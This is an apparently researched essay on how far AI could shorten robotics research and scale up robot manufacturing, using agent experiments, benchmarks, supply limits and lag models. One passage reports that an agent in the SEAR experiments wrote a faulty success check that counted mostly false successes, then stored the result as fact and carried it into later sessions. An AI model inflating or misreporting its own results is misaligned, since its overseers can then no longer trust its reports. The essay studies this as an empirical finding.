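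Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed some wrong information online and dismissed the easiest way to connect until the organizers gave them a hint. But that team was faster at writing a program to steer the robot and at tracking its position. The Claude team wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

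In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the programming to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands.

| Four tasks that both teams had finished | Time |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

That is 38 times as fast as the team without AI. But the people in this comparison were beginners who spent much of their day connecting to unfamiliar hardware, which a robotics engineer would do much faster. They also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed them more than it would slow others. Claude still couldn't guide the ball back, although a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that did.

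### Agents that run the experiments

Earlier language models helped robotics research mainly in simulation. In Eureka, a model wrote a reward function, the score that a robot's training program tries to maximize, and revised it after seeing how training went. The simulator ran thousands of trials a minute. DrEureka used a model to choose how much to vary the simulated physics, so that the learned skill would work on a real robot. People tested the skill on the real robot only after the revisions had stopped.

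In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) moved the whole loop onto real robots. Their coding agents read papers, change the training code, run the robot, study the recordings and try again. People first provide a few minutes of success and failure examples and check the tools the agents build to reset the scene and judge the outcome. The agents then work alone.

The agents reached 99% success on tasks such as putting pins into small holes and cutting a zip tie, although the robot had up to eight tries each time. Simulation poorly predicted how hard the real work would be. All three agents that Xiao and colleagues compared could push a T-shaped block into place in a simulator, but two failed with a real block.

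They also found that going from one robot and one agent to eight of each cut the time for the T-shaped block from about five hours to two. For the pins, the time fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes.

This gives a rough estimate of the parallelization exponent, λ, from robotics itself. Eight times as much of every input made research about 2.5 times faster on the first task, so λ is ln(2.5)/ln(8), or 0.44. The pin task gives about 0.4. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's value of 0.75, research would have been almost five times faster. If 0.44 applied to robotics in general, a hundred times as much thinking would speed up research about 4 times, compared with 11 times at 0.75, with the cognitive share still at 0.7. But two tasks that take a few hours are weak evidence, and longer projects may have more work to divide among agents.

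The robots also stood idle while the agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model. With eight robots, each was idle more of the time, partly because the agents had to read one another's work. So thinking was still part of the bottleneck, and a faster language model could have sped up this research without more robots, but only until the robots were busy all the time.

### Practice that overstates success

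An agent that tries often enough will sometimes succeed by luck. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by comparing one long session with the best of three short ones that used the same total time. The short sessions did about as well when a model could solve the task early, but the long session did better when the first success took longer than a short session lasted. So on harder tasks the agents were making progress, not just getting lucky.

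Agents practiced each of five tasks on a real two-armed robot for up to 12 hours, starting with no saved skills. An operator then set up ten new scenes for each finished program. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 70%, GPT-6 Astra's 41% and Claude Opus 5's 36%. Most practice sessions could end early after ten successes in a row. Six sessions did, but only one of the resulting programs succeeded in all ten new scenes, and two succeeded in four each.

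The agents had reset the scenes themselves and rarely created difficult starting positions. In a simulated experiment, one agent wrote a faulty check for success. Of the 699 successes the check reported, 91% were false. The agent saved the check's result as a fact and carried the mistake into its later sessions. So for now, people still have to design the tests.

Wang and colleagues also had agents train a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The main limit was the number of successful demonstrations. In one simulator, the trained model succeeded 21% of the time on tasks with fewer than 50 demonstrations and 94% of the time on tasks with 300 or more. That simulator produced only about a seventh as many demonstrations per hour as a faster one, so even research without real robots can spend a lot of time waiting for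 trials.

The demonstrations came from programs the agents had already written, and the trained network rarely outperformed those programs. This method saves people the work of collecting demonstrations for a skill the agents partly have, but it helps much less with a skill they lack. Without it, a person usually teleoperates the robot through the same task hundreds of times, as a roboticist explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*.

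The most encouraging result for hands came from a different robot, whose hand has 22 joints. An agent taught it to type random digits on a number pad at more than five keys a second, with two and a half hours of practice on the physical robot. Wang and colleagues later found it hard to build an accurate simulation of that hand, so practice on the real one may remain necessary.

### From one task to a whole project

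Speeding up one task a lot can speed up the whole project only a little. Suppose the four robot-dog tasks were half of a longer project, and the other half was 361 minutes of physical testing that AI couldn't shorten. Without AI, the project would take 722 minutes. With Claude doing the programming 38 times as fast, it would take about 371 minutes, making the whole project 1.9 times as fast. Even instant programming would leave 361 minutes of testing, so AI could at most double the project's speed.

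In general, if AI makes a share f of the work k times as fast, and the steps follow one another, the speed-up of the whole project is

s = 1 / (1 − f + f/k)

A forecast that s will reach 2.4 requires AI to speed up at least 58% of the work, however fast it does its part, and a forecast of 11 requires at least 91%. A share of 91% is hard to imagine in a project where engineers spend a month waiting for a new gripper to arrive, unless AI can also reduce the number of grippers the project needs.

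The robot-dog comparison is also limited to tasks that the teams finished, which excludes fetching the ball. If AI makes nine steps of a project nearly instant but can't do the tenth, the project still takes as long as a person needs for the tenth.

### What AI can do as the controller

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid for ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practiced each task five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

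The average combines very uneven results. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. A score of 61% therefore doesn't mean a robot could do 61% of housework.

Google DeepMind reported a higher figure, 96% success, in November 2026 for a humanoid on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants. The robot picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, this was a proof of concept, and DeepMind didn't disclose the number of trials or how long each took. If a line needed 120 brackets an hour, a 4% failure rate would mean about five mistakes an hour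 for someone to correct.

*谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that the humanoid's maker said a few weeks of extra training had improved performance a lot, and that little of the gain was lost on the real factory line. A few weeks is short for one factory job that thousands of robots could then do, but long for a repair that a mechanic sees once a year.

Success on one task can also be a poor predictor of success on a similar one. DeepMind's previous robot model succeeded in 92% of trials at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% at screwing one in, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

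Speed is another obstacle. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints directly takes about 83 commands a second, and the language models they tested could give fewer than one. Models can get around this by writing a program in advance, but then they can't correct its mistakes. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored 88% when it watched and directed every movement, and 41% with its finished programs. The median robot time across models was 12.8 minutes for the watched attempts and 3.8 minutes for the programs.

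These results suggest that H is smaller than some roboticists thought. The roboticist interviewed by Scientific American had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but robots at the company Physical Intelligence learned both from video alone. That weakens Brooks's argument about touch, at least for tasks of that difficulty, but it isn't evidence that the hands would survive a year of factory work.

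### How fast robots improve without AI researchers

A speed-up multiplies a baseline rate of progress. Forethought guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, based on two figures from Goldman Sachs. The bank reported that robot costs had recently fallen by 40% a year, a rate that halves them in 1.4 years. It had earlier forecast a fall of 15–20% a year, which would halve them in three to four years.

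At one to four years per doubling, a tenfold improvement takes 3 to 13 years. But these figures measure cost, and a cheaper robot isn't necessarily more capable. Prices can also fall because factories make more robots, without any new research. The figures are therefore a weak basis for H if the missing invention is a durable hand.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks ability instead. It rates robot policies by how often they outscore one another on the same benchmarks, with the best policy of October 2024 as the reference. For two years, the leading policy's odds of outscoring the reference doubled about every five months. Since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks, and they are now roughly 100 to 1. A chess player who wins a hundred games for every loss isn't a hundred times better, and these odds likewise overstate the gain in ability.

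The best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks in one benchmark. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in model fees, or $230 an hour, excluding the cost of the robot. Playground calculates that another year at the recent pace would raise the success rate to about nine in ten and cut the cost to $12. At the older pace, the rate would reach only about one in four. The difference between those forecasts depends on less than three months of data, and two model releases eight days apart account for most of the jump.

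Tests on physical robots show a similar jump, however. The robotics company XDOF measured a 19.6% success rate for GPT-6 Astra on 16 two-armed tasks and 41.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model was the first to tie a knot in a rope or spread out a T-shirt in this test. XDOF's six stations can run 480 trials a day, which is plenty to measure a success rate of 41%. Showing 99.99% reliability would require 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take the stations two months.

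Most of the jump to the faster trend came from general-purpose models acting as controllers, while specialized robot models stayed on the slower trend, so the faster trend doesn't measure s. If AI researchers were already making robotics labs several times as productive, the specialized models should be improving faster too. They may do so later, since new research methods take time to show up in released models.

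The trend is evidence against forecasting robotics progress separately from AI progress. Among 21 language models, the better coders were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The newest leaders control robots better than their coding scores predict, which Playground attributes to AI companies training them specifically for robots. Whether the gains come from general ability or robot-specific training, a year of fast AI progress would probably also improve robot control.

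### Measurements nobody has made

The most useful experiment not yet done would follow professional robotics teams, some with AI and some without, until their robots met the same standard in places the teams hadn't seen. It would also record how long each team spent thinking, programming, building and waiting. Those records would give f, which matters more than k once AI is much faster than people at its part of the work.

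A second experiment would vary the number of agents and the number of robots separately. Xiao and colleagues always paired one agent with one robot, so their results can't show how well one can replace the other. Testing eight agents on one robot, and then one agent on eight robots, would give a first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between thinking and hardware. The speed-up estimates of 2.4 and 11 differ only in the value they assume for this elasticity.

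Hardware research is the largest gap in this evidence. In all of these experiments, the agents worked with robots that people had already designed and built. None of the experiments measured how quickly an AI could develop a stronger motor, a longer-lasting finger or a better touch sensor. If such work makes up 60% of the remaining research and AI can't speed it up, s can't exceed 1.7, even if AI does all the programming instantly.

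## The time it takes to build the robots

Even with a perfect robot design, nearly all manual work would remain unautomated until factories had built hundreds of millions of robots. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. At that rate, building 500 million would take about 31,000 years, and speeding up research by a factor of 11 or even 1,000 wouldn't change that figure. The production lag depends on how quickly manufacturers can increase output.

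Research can help output grow, for example by finding a design that needs fewer scarce parts. But someone still has to pour concrete, install machine tools and cut gears, which takes time even when money is plentiful.

### How many robots factories make now

Denain and Rivière estimated production for five kinds of robot.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double, 2022–2025 |
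|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The humanoid trend is the fastest and the least reliable. Output doubles easily when it starts from a few hundred machines, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can't do much useful work yet. Four-legged robots are better evidence, since companies buy them for inspection and security.

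Counts for the first half of 2026 differ by almost a factor of two. The six-month trend implies about 21,000 humanoids, and Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, gives a similar figure. But 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, cites an industry official who put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000. Definitions may explain part of the gap. The manufacturer Unitree, for example, leaves wheeled models out of its total, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026).

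On either count, factories do not limit humanoids today. In *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, Li (2026) argues that production has outpaced proven demand, and that the next test is whether the robots work reliably and cheaply enough to justify making so many.

### What wars show about sudden demand

If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, demand for them would jump. Denain and Rivière looked for past jumps of this kind and found most of them in wars. The last column of the table shows the growth during each jump divided by the growth before it.

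| Product | Yearly growth in output before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 times | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 1.2 |
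| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 times | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière treat accelerations of 1.4 to 2.2 as the most relevant range and apply them to a jump in demand at the end of 2027. They expect factories to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year by then, with output doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. An acceleration of 1.4 would raise that growth to 3.5-fold a year, and 2.2 would raise it to 5.5-fold. After three years, output would be roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year.

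It's hard to say whether using wartime examples makes this forecast too high or too low. Nobody could order a car company to make robots the way a wartime government can order it to make tanks. But a machine that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more to its buyers than any product in the table. Starting from almost nothing can also cause delays. The rubber industry grew very fast and still took four years to build.

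### Factories and gears

Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think that with no limit on spending, a robot factory in China would take 6 to 9 months to build, compared with the usual 10 to 12. Building one takes two years or more in most Western countries, although a company there could refit an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months.

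The number of factories needed is less daunting. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or around 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000. Most of these jobs don't require advanced skills, so companies could train the factory staff during construction.

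Parts are a tighter limit. Most of them, such as cameras, batteries and bearings, are already made in enormous numbers. The exception is the precision reducer, a set of gears that lowers a motor's speed to increase its turning force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. A fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so each type limits output to about 500,000 humanoids a year. That assumes humanoid makers get the entire supply, leaving none for other customers, including makers of four-legged robots, which also use planetary reducers. If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach the limit in about 2028.

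Hands that solve the dexterity problem would make the shortage worse, which could lengthen the production lag. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if most companies chose similar designs, each robot could need three times as many reducers.

Reducers are still much easier to make than computer chips, because suppliers work to tolerances of micrometers instead of nanometers and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 even without a jump in demand. If demand does jump, they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

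The table combines the limits from factories and parts, again with demand jumping at the end of 2027.

| Yearly rate of output at the end of 2030 | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–20 million | No estimate |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

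The figures for humanoid robots are lower than the wartime comparison suggests because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. Even 10 million robots a year is few compared with the billions of people who do physical work.

Because these forecasts leave out AI managers and robots that build robots, they fit a world where robots improve before cognitive automation arrives. They probably understate how fast production could grow after T, when AI could manage the expansion from the first day.

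### AI directing human workers

Forethought divides the growth of an AI-run industrial economy into three stages. In the first, AI directs human manual workers. In the second, robots replace those workers and build more robots. In the third, very small machines (nanotechnology) do the building. The first two stages determine the production lag, while the third mostly affects how fast growth could eventually become.

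The first stage can start at T, and Forethought expects it to raise physical output about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Increase |
|---|---|
| Workers become more productive | 2 times |
| Companies become better organized | 3 times |
| More people do manual work | 2 times |
| Total, rounded down from 12 | About 10 times |

The first two numbers are based on existing differences in productivity. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Forethought assumes that AI could bring all workers and firms close to the level of the best.

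Each factor looks somewhat generous for robot production. In the US, 62.4% of workers are in cognitive occupations, so doubling the manual workforce would mean moving about 60% of those people into manual jobs. Poorer countries could expand their manual workforce much less, because most people there already do manual work. The best firms also tend to have better equipment, which good advice can't quickly supply. If a robot factory is waiting for reducers, faster assembly workers won't increase its output.

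The gain would still be valuable. A tenfold increase equals 3.3 doublings, so if robot output would otherwise double every year, the increase saves more than three years. A threefold increase saves about 19 months.

### Robots that build robots

The most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years. Forethought estimates, using two methods, that factories run by AI and staffed by robots could double the stock in about a year with today's physical technology.

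One estimate of how quickly factories could build more factories starts from US manufacturing, which produces about $2.60 of value a year for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment it uses. If all of that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in roughly two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

The other calculation estimates how soon a humanoid would earn back what it cost to build. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night under expert direction might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But today's price is for robots built in existing factories, and building new factories quickly is expensive. Including that expense raises the estimate to one or two years, and free AI engineering lowers it to about one year.

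A year is a rough central guess. The same appendix ends with "a few years" as the likely time for the first doublings, and cites solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which all doubled about every two years when demand was high.

Neither calculation subtracts robots that wear out. Timothy B. Lee raises this problem in the debate with Ajeya Cotra, with the example of a robot that goes back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn down. If new robots alone would double the stock in a year, an average working life of five years lengthens the doubling time to 1.4 years, and a life of two years lengthens it to 3.6 years. With a life of one year, robots wear out faster than factories replace them, and the stock shrinks.

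Cotra asks Lee whether forecasters should extrapolate once everyone agrees that the bodies are good enough and production is doubling every year. Lee agrees that costs and output become quite predictable at that point, but thinks durability does not. Lee expects 10 to 20 years between the first working prototype and 100 million to a billion robots.

### How experience shortens each doubling

Factories get cheaper at making things as they make more of them. Under Wright's law, named after an aircraft engineer who noticed the pattern in the 1930s, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. If it takes k doublings to halve the cost, then after n doublings

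cost = starting cost × 2^(−n/k)

When robots cost half as much to make, the same effort produces twice as many, so their number doubles in half the time. The doubling time therefore shrinks by the same formula as the cost.

Past estimates of k vary a lot. Forethought lists 1 to 2.5 for hardware industries, 2 to 10 for energy, 3 for the whole economy and 0.2 for computer chips. The only figure for robots is 1, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't provide the underlying data. Forethought expects a value between 1 and 5.

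Suppose there are one million capable robots and physical automation needs 500 million. That takes nine doublings, or about nine years if each one takes a year. If k is 3, every doubling takes 21% less time than the one before, and all nine take 4.2 years.

The later doublings are then hard to believe. In the ninth, factories would have to build about 250 million robots in eight weeks, but a new factory takes months to build. A crude correction is to assume that every doubling takes at least six months. This shows roughly how much construction time matters, though six months isn't a strict physical minimum, since one factory can equip several new ones at once.

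| From 1 million to 500 million robots | No minimum | At least six months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| No learning, one year per doubling | 9 years | 9 years |
| Cost halves every 5 doublings | 5.5 years | 5.9 years |
| Cost halves every 3 doublings | 4.2 years | 5.4 years |
| Cost halves with every doubling | 2 years | 5 years |

With the minimum, it hardly matters how fast factories learn, as long as they learn at all. The three rates of learning give answers within a year of each other.

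Wright's law describes how people have learned from making things, and superintelligent AI might learn faster. A commenter on Forethought's post argued that AI should need fewer doublings of production to halve the cost, because it would learn more from each experiment. One of the post's authors replied that this would shift the cost curve only once. If AI learned ten times as much from each robot, it would start with the equivalent of ten times the experience, but each later doubling of production would cut the cost by the same percentage as before.

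The reader countered that rich ten-year-olds running a robot company surely wouldn't match Tesla just by making ten times as many robots. The author thought the children would reach a plateau where making more robots taught them nothing, and that people might reach one before AI does. But a permanently steeper curve would mean that AI's advantage per robot kept growing, from 10 times to more than 1,000, and the author saw no clear reason for that. The author conceded that AI might discover better ways of developing technology, much as people discovered the scientific method, and that such gains could look like a steeper curve if they came gradually.

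The disagreement affects long-run growth more than the production lag. With k at 3, a one-time tenfold gain in learning cuts the first doubling from 12 months to 5.6, and all nine doublings take 2 years in total. If the curve is instead twice as steep, with k at 1.5, the total is 2.7 years. With the six-month minimum for each doubling, the totals are 4.5 and 5.1 years.

### What the rest of industry has to supply

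Robots need steel, electricity and machine tools, so their number can't keep doubling unless those industries grow too. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026), Damon Binder uses the US input-output tables to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if machines do all the work and every industry keeps using its present methods. If $100 of buildings and equipment can make $70 more a year, after replacing what wears out, the economy grows at a rate of 0.7 and doubles in about a year.

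The table shows Binder's results with plants running around the clock, as in a wartime emergency. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labor costs nothing | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Companies pay for robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 1 year |
| Equipment takes a month to come into use, and buildings take six | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
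| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The robots in this calculation cost $30,000 each. In a later summary, Binder writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't affect growth significantly. In the Part 1 figures, though, that rise lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 years to 1.5, which adds about five years over nine doublings.

Today's economy can't grow at these rates yet because it produces the wrong mix of goods. Machinery is 1.1% of US output but would be 17% in the fastest-growing economy, and basic metals would rise from 0.6% to 6.7%. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* (2026), Binder calculates how quickly industry could make this change while people consume as much as they do now. Binder uses energy output as a measure of the economy's overall size.

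| Years until energy output reaches | Today's working hours | Around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's level | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

These figures assume that new plants work as soon as companies pay for them. Realistic construction times raise the 2.4 years to about four.

The first doubling is slow mainly because machinery, metals and power plants are scarce, and less because robots are. Binder's summary notes that the economy would start with few autonomous robots, but in the Part 2 model, making them is "not a significant constraint" compared with producing energy and raw materials. Robot manufacturing takes up only 1.4% of output even in the fastest-growing economy. With plants running around the clock, the robot count passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

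That is faster than starting with a million robots and doubling the number every year for nine years, even though the model starts with almost no robots and assumes no learning. Early on, robot makers can take steel, motors and workers from other industries, so they can grow much faster than the economy. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, which would make physical goods more expensive at first.

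Binder claims in *The AI industrial explosion part 5* that making robots at scale takes "only a few years." The model starts when machines can already do every job, so this estimate applies only after engineers know what to build.

### Which waits AI and money can shorten

A modeler can split the production lag into an initial wait and a series of doublings:

production lag = B + N × d

B is the wait for the first new factories, N is the number of doublings from the robots already in use to the number required, and d is the average time per doubling.

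B behaves most like a fixed lag. It is 6 to 9 months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. A larger AI workforce can shorten the planning much more easily than the construction. Robot crews could eventually speed up construction too, and Binder suggests three to six months for large plants. But that requires many robots, so it does little to speed up the first factories.

N depends on earlier investment in robots. If companies already have eight million capable robots instead of one million, they need three fewer doublings. If each doubling takes a year, that saves three years, regardless of later AI progress.

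AI has the most influence on d, through better factory management, learning and longer working hours. But construction time also limits d, since every round of growth needs new buildings. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, a two-year delay for buildings lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.4 years, which adds almost five years over nine doublings. Adding the two-year delay only once, at the start, would underestimate its effect by almost three years. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* (2026) points out that these delays matter more as growth gets faster.

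Extra investment helps most when there is very little of it. In a simple version of the Part 2 model, investors put a share f of GDP into a fully automated sector that grows at rate g. If v is the amount of capital needed for each dollar of yearly output, the economy doubles after

ln(1 + g × v / f) / g

years. Investing 13% of GDP, about what the US now spends on physical capital, gives a doubling in about five years. Investing 0.1% gives about twelve, so 130 times less money adds only seven years. At the other extreme, the full model shows almost no benefit from saving more than about 70% of GDP, because the machinery and metals industries can't expand any faster.

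Companies can also remove B from the lag by building factories before the designs are ready. Chinese manufacturers may be doing this now, since they are making more humanoids than customers have found uses for. Even if better bodies require new assembly lines, almost any robot with joints will still need the reducers.

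## How each structure changes the length and sensitivity of the delay

Two modelers can agree on how much robotics research is left and still get design lags that differ by a factor of ten. The example below shows how by running the same assumptions through each structure. The assumptions are illustrative, and the results are not a published forecast.

Suppose robotics needs 20 more years of human-only research, and cognitive automation arrives in T years. If people work at today's pace until then, 16 years of that research remain when T is 4, and 10 years remain when T is 10.

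### The same case in every structure

A modeler who expects cognitive automation in 4 years (T) might set the fixed lag (D) at 16 years, because that much research would remain. In a fixed-lag model, D stays at 16 even if T moves to 10. If robotics has its own schedule, good robot designs arrive 20 years from now regardless of AI progress, so moving T to 10 shortens D to 10.

If growth in computing power instead automates all tasks in order of difficulty, slower growth lengthens the lag. For example, if computing grows more slowly than expected, so that cognitive automation takes 10 years instead of 4, every later step also takes 2.5 times as long, and the lag grows from 16 years to 40.

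In the research model, the design lag is (20 − T)/s. The table uses three speed-ups from the research equation: 3.35 for ten times as much cognitive labor, 11.2 for a hundred times as much, and 2.42 for a hundred times as much when thinking and experiments are poor substitutes. In the last row, cognitive labor is at today's level at time T and then grows fivefold a year, so the speed-up keeps rising.

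| Structure | Design lag if T = 4 | Design lag if T = 10 | Designs ready, years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate schedule | 16 | 10 | 20 or 20 |
| Fixed lag | 16 | 16 | 20 or 26 |
| One scale of difficulty | 16 | 40 | 20 or 50 |
| Research, s = 2.42 | 6.6 | 4.1 | 10.6 or 14.1 |
| Research, s = 3.35 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 8.8 or 13.0 |
| Research, s = 11.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 5.4 or 10.9 |
| Research, labor growing fivefold a year | 3.2 | 2.7 | 7.2 or 12.7 |

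The first three structures agree when T is 4 only because the modeler tuned them to. When T is 10, their dates are up to 30 years apart. A reader who sees results for only one value of T can't tell which structure produced them.

Even a modest speed-up shortens a long wait considerably. When T is 4, a speed-up of 2.42 cuts the 16-year wait by more than nine years. Raising the speed-up to 11.2 cuts only another five.

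### Adding three years of production

These figures cover design alone. Suppose it takes another three years to build enough robots, and production starts only when the designs are finished.

At a speed-up of 11.2, the total robotics lag is 4.4 years if T is 4 and 3.9 years if T is 10. Production accounts for about two-thirds of the lag if T is 4 and three-quarters if T is 10. At a speed-up of 3.35, those shares fall to 38% and 50%. With the fixed 16-year design lag, production is only 16% of the total.

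Production takes longer than design when the speed-up exceeds the remaining human-only years of research divided by the production lag. With a three-year production lag, the threshold is a speed-up of 5.3 when 16 years of research remain and 3.3 when 10 remain. For someone who expects AI to transform robotics research, factories are therefore a bigger concern than the research. At a speed-up of 11.2, one extra year of construction delays robots as much as 11.2 extra human-only years of research.

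Three years may also be too long for the later T. Manufacturers would have six more years to build robots and expand the supply of parts before cognitive automation, so they would need fewer doublings afterward.

### How far each assumption moves the date

In the research model, physical automation arrives after

T + (H − T)/s + L

years, where L is the production lag and H is the human-only research remaining today. The formula applies as long as some research is left at T.

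If cognitive automation comes a year later than expected, people complete one more year of research in the meantime, which would have taken AI 1/s years. Physical automation therefore comes 1 − 1/s years later.

| Structure | Delay if T comes a year later | Delay from one more human-only year of research |
|---|---|---|
| Separate schedule | None | 1 year, if the modeler revises the schedule |
| Fixed lag | 1 year | 1 year, if the modeler revises D |
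| Research, s = 2.42 | 0.59 years | 0.41 years |
| Research, s = 3.35 | 0.70 years | 0.30 years |
| Research, s = 11.2 | 0.91 years | 0.09 years |

With a large speed-up, physical automation moves almost year for year with T, so the research model behaves much like a short fixed lag made up mostly of production time. With a speed-up close to 1, AI's arrival hardly affects the research, so the model is nearly the same as the separate schedule.

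With a fixed lag of 16 years, the wait is long and the robotics date depends fully on T. The research equation can't produce both results at any constant speed-up, because anything that lengthens the wait also makes the date depend more on human research done before T. To get both, a modeler needs a cause of delay that begins only when cognitive automation arrives. Regulation could be one, if officials start writing rules for robots only after capable robots look imminent.

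### Where the uncertainty goes

With a fixed lag, all the uncertainty about the delay is in one number, the length of the lag in years. In the research model, the uncertainty comes from the amount of research left, the cognitive share of research (γ), how well thinking can substitute for experiments, and the production lag.

These inputs don't all affect the delay equally. The table starts from the fastest constant speed-up, where T is 4, there is a hundred times as much cognitive labor, and the total lag is 4.4 years, including production.

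| Change in one assumption | Years added to the lag |
|---|---|
| 10 more human-only years of research | 0.9 |
| Parallelization exponent of 0.44 instead of 0.75 | 2.4 |
| Cognitive share of 0.4 instead of 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Production takes 6 years instead of 3 | 3.0 |
| Elasticity of substitution of 0.5 instead of 1 | 5.2 |
| Cognitive share of 0.4 and elasticity of 0.5 together | 9.5 |

The value of 0.44 is the rough estimate from robots pushing a T-shaped block, so every change in the table is within the range that people seriously disagree about. Adding ten years of research corresponds to a large mistake about how hard robotics is, yet it has the smallest effect of these changes.

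Lowering the cognitive share from 0.7 to 0.4 cuts the speed-up from about 11 to 4. With a thousand times as much cognitive labor, the same change would cut it from 38 to 8. The more AI researchers a forecaster expects, the more the forecast depends on this parameter.

The last row shows why changing one assumption at a time can mislead. If cognitive labor contributes less to research and also substitutes poorly for experiments, a hundredfold increase in it makes research only about 1.5 times faster. The design lag is then 11 years, not far from the 16 years a fixed-lag modeler would have chosen.

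A research model can also make a forecast look more precise than it is. Suppose a forecaster thinks robotics needs between 10 and 40 more human-only years. If T is 4, the fixed lag is between 6 and 36 years. If the speed-up is between 2.42 and 11.2, the design lag is between about six months and 15 years. The design lag's range is about half as wide in years, but its upper end is 28 times its lower end, compared with 6 times for the fixed lag.

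Neither range includes the possibility that the delay never ends. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee gives a 10% or 20% chance that AI never becomes able to sustain itself without people. Dividing a finite amount of research by a speed-up always gives a finite lag, so a modeler who shares Lee's doubt has to add the probability of "never" separately.

### AI help before cognitive automation

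The example so far assumes that AI gives robotics researchers no extra help until T and then suddenly makes them several times faster. Some help will probably come earlier, because engineers can use an AI that writes good control software even if it can't yet do every other remote job.

Suppose the speed-up rises exponentially from 1 today to its full value, s, at T. Its average over that period is (s − 1)/ln(s). If s is 11.2, the average is 4.2, so researchers complete about 17 human-only years of work in the first 4 calendar years.

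| Final speed-up | T = 4, sudden help | T = 4, gradual help | T = 10, sudden help | T = 10, gradual help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.42 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| 3.35 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| 11.2 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | None |

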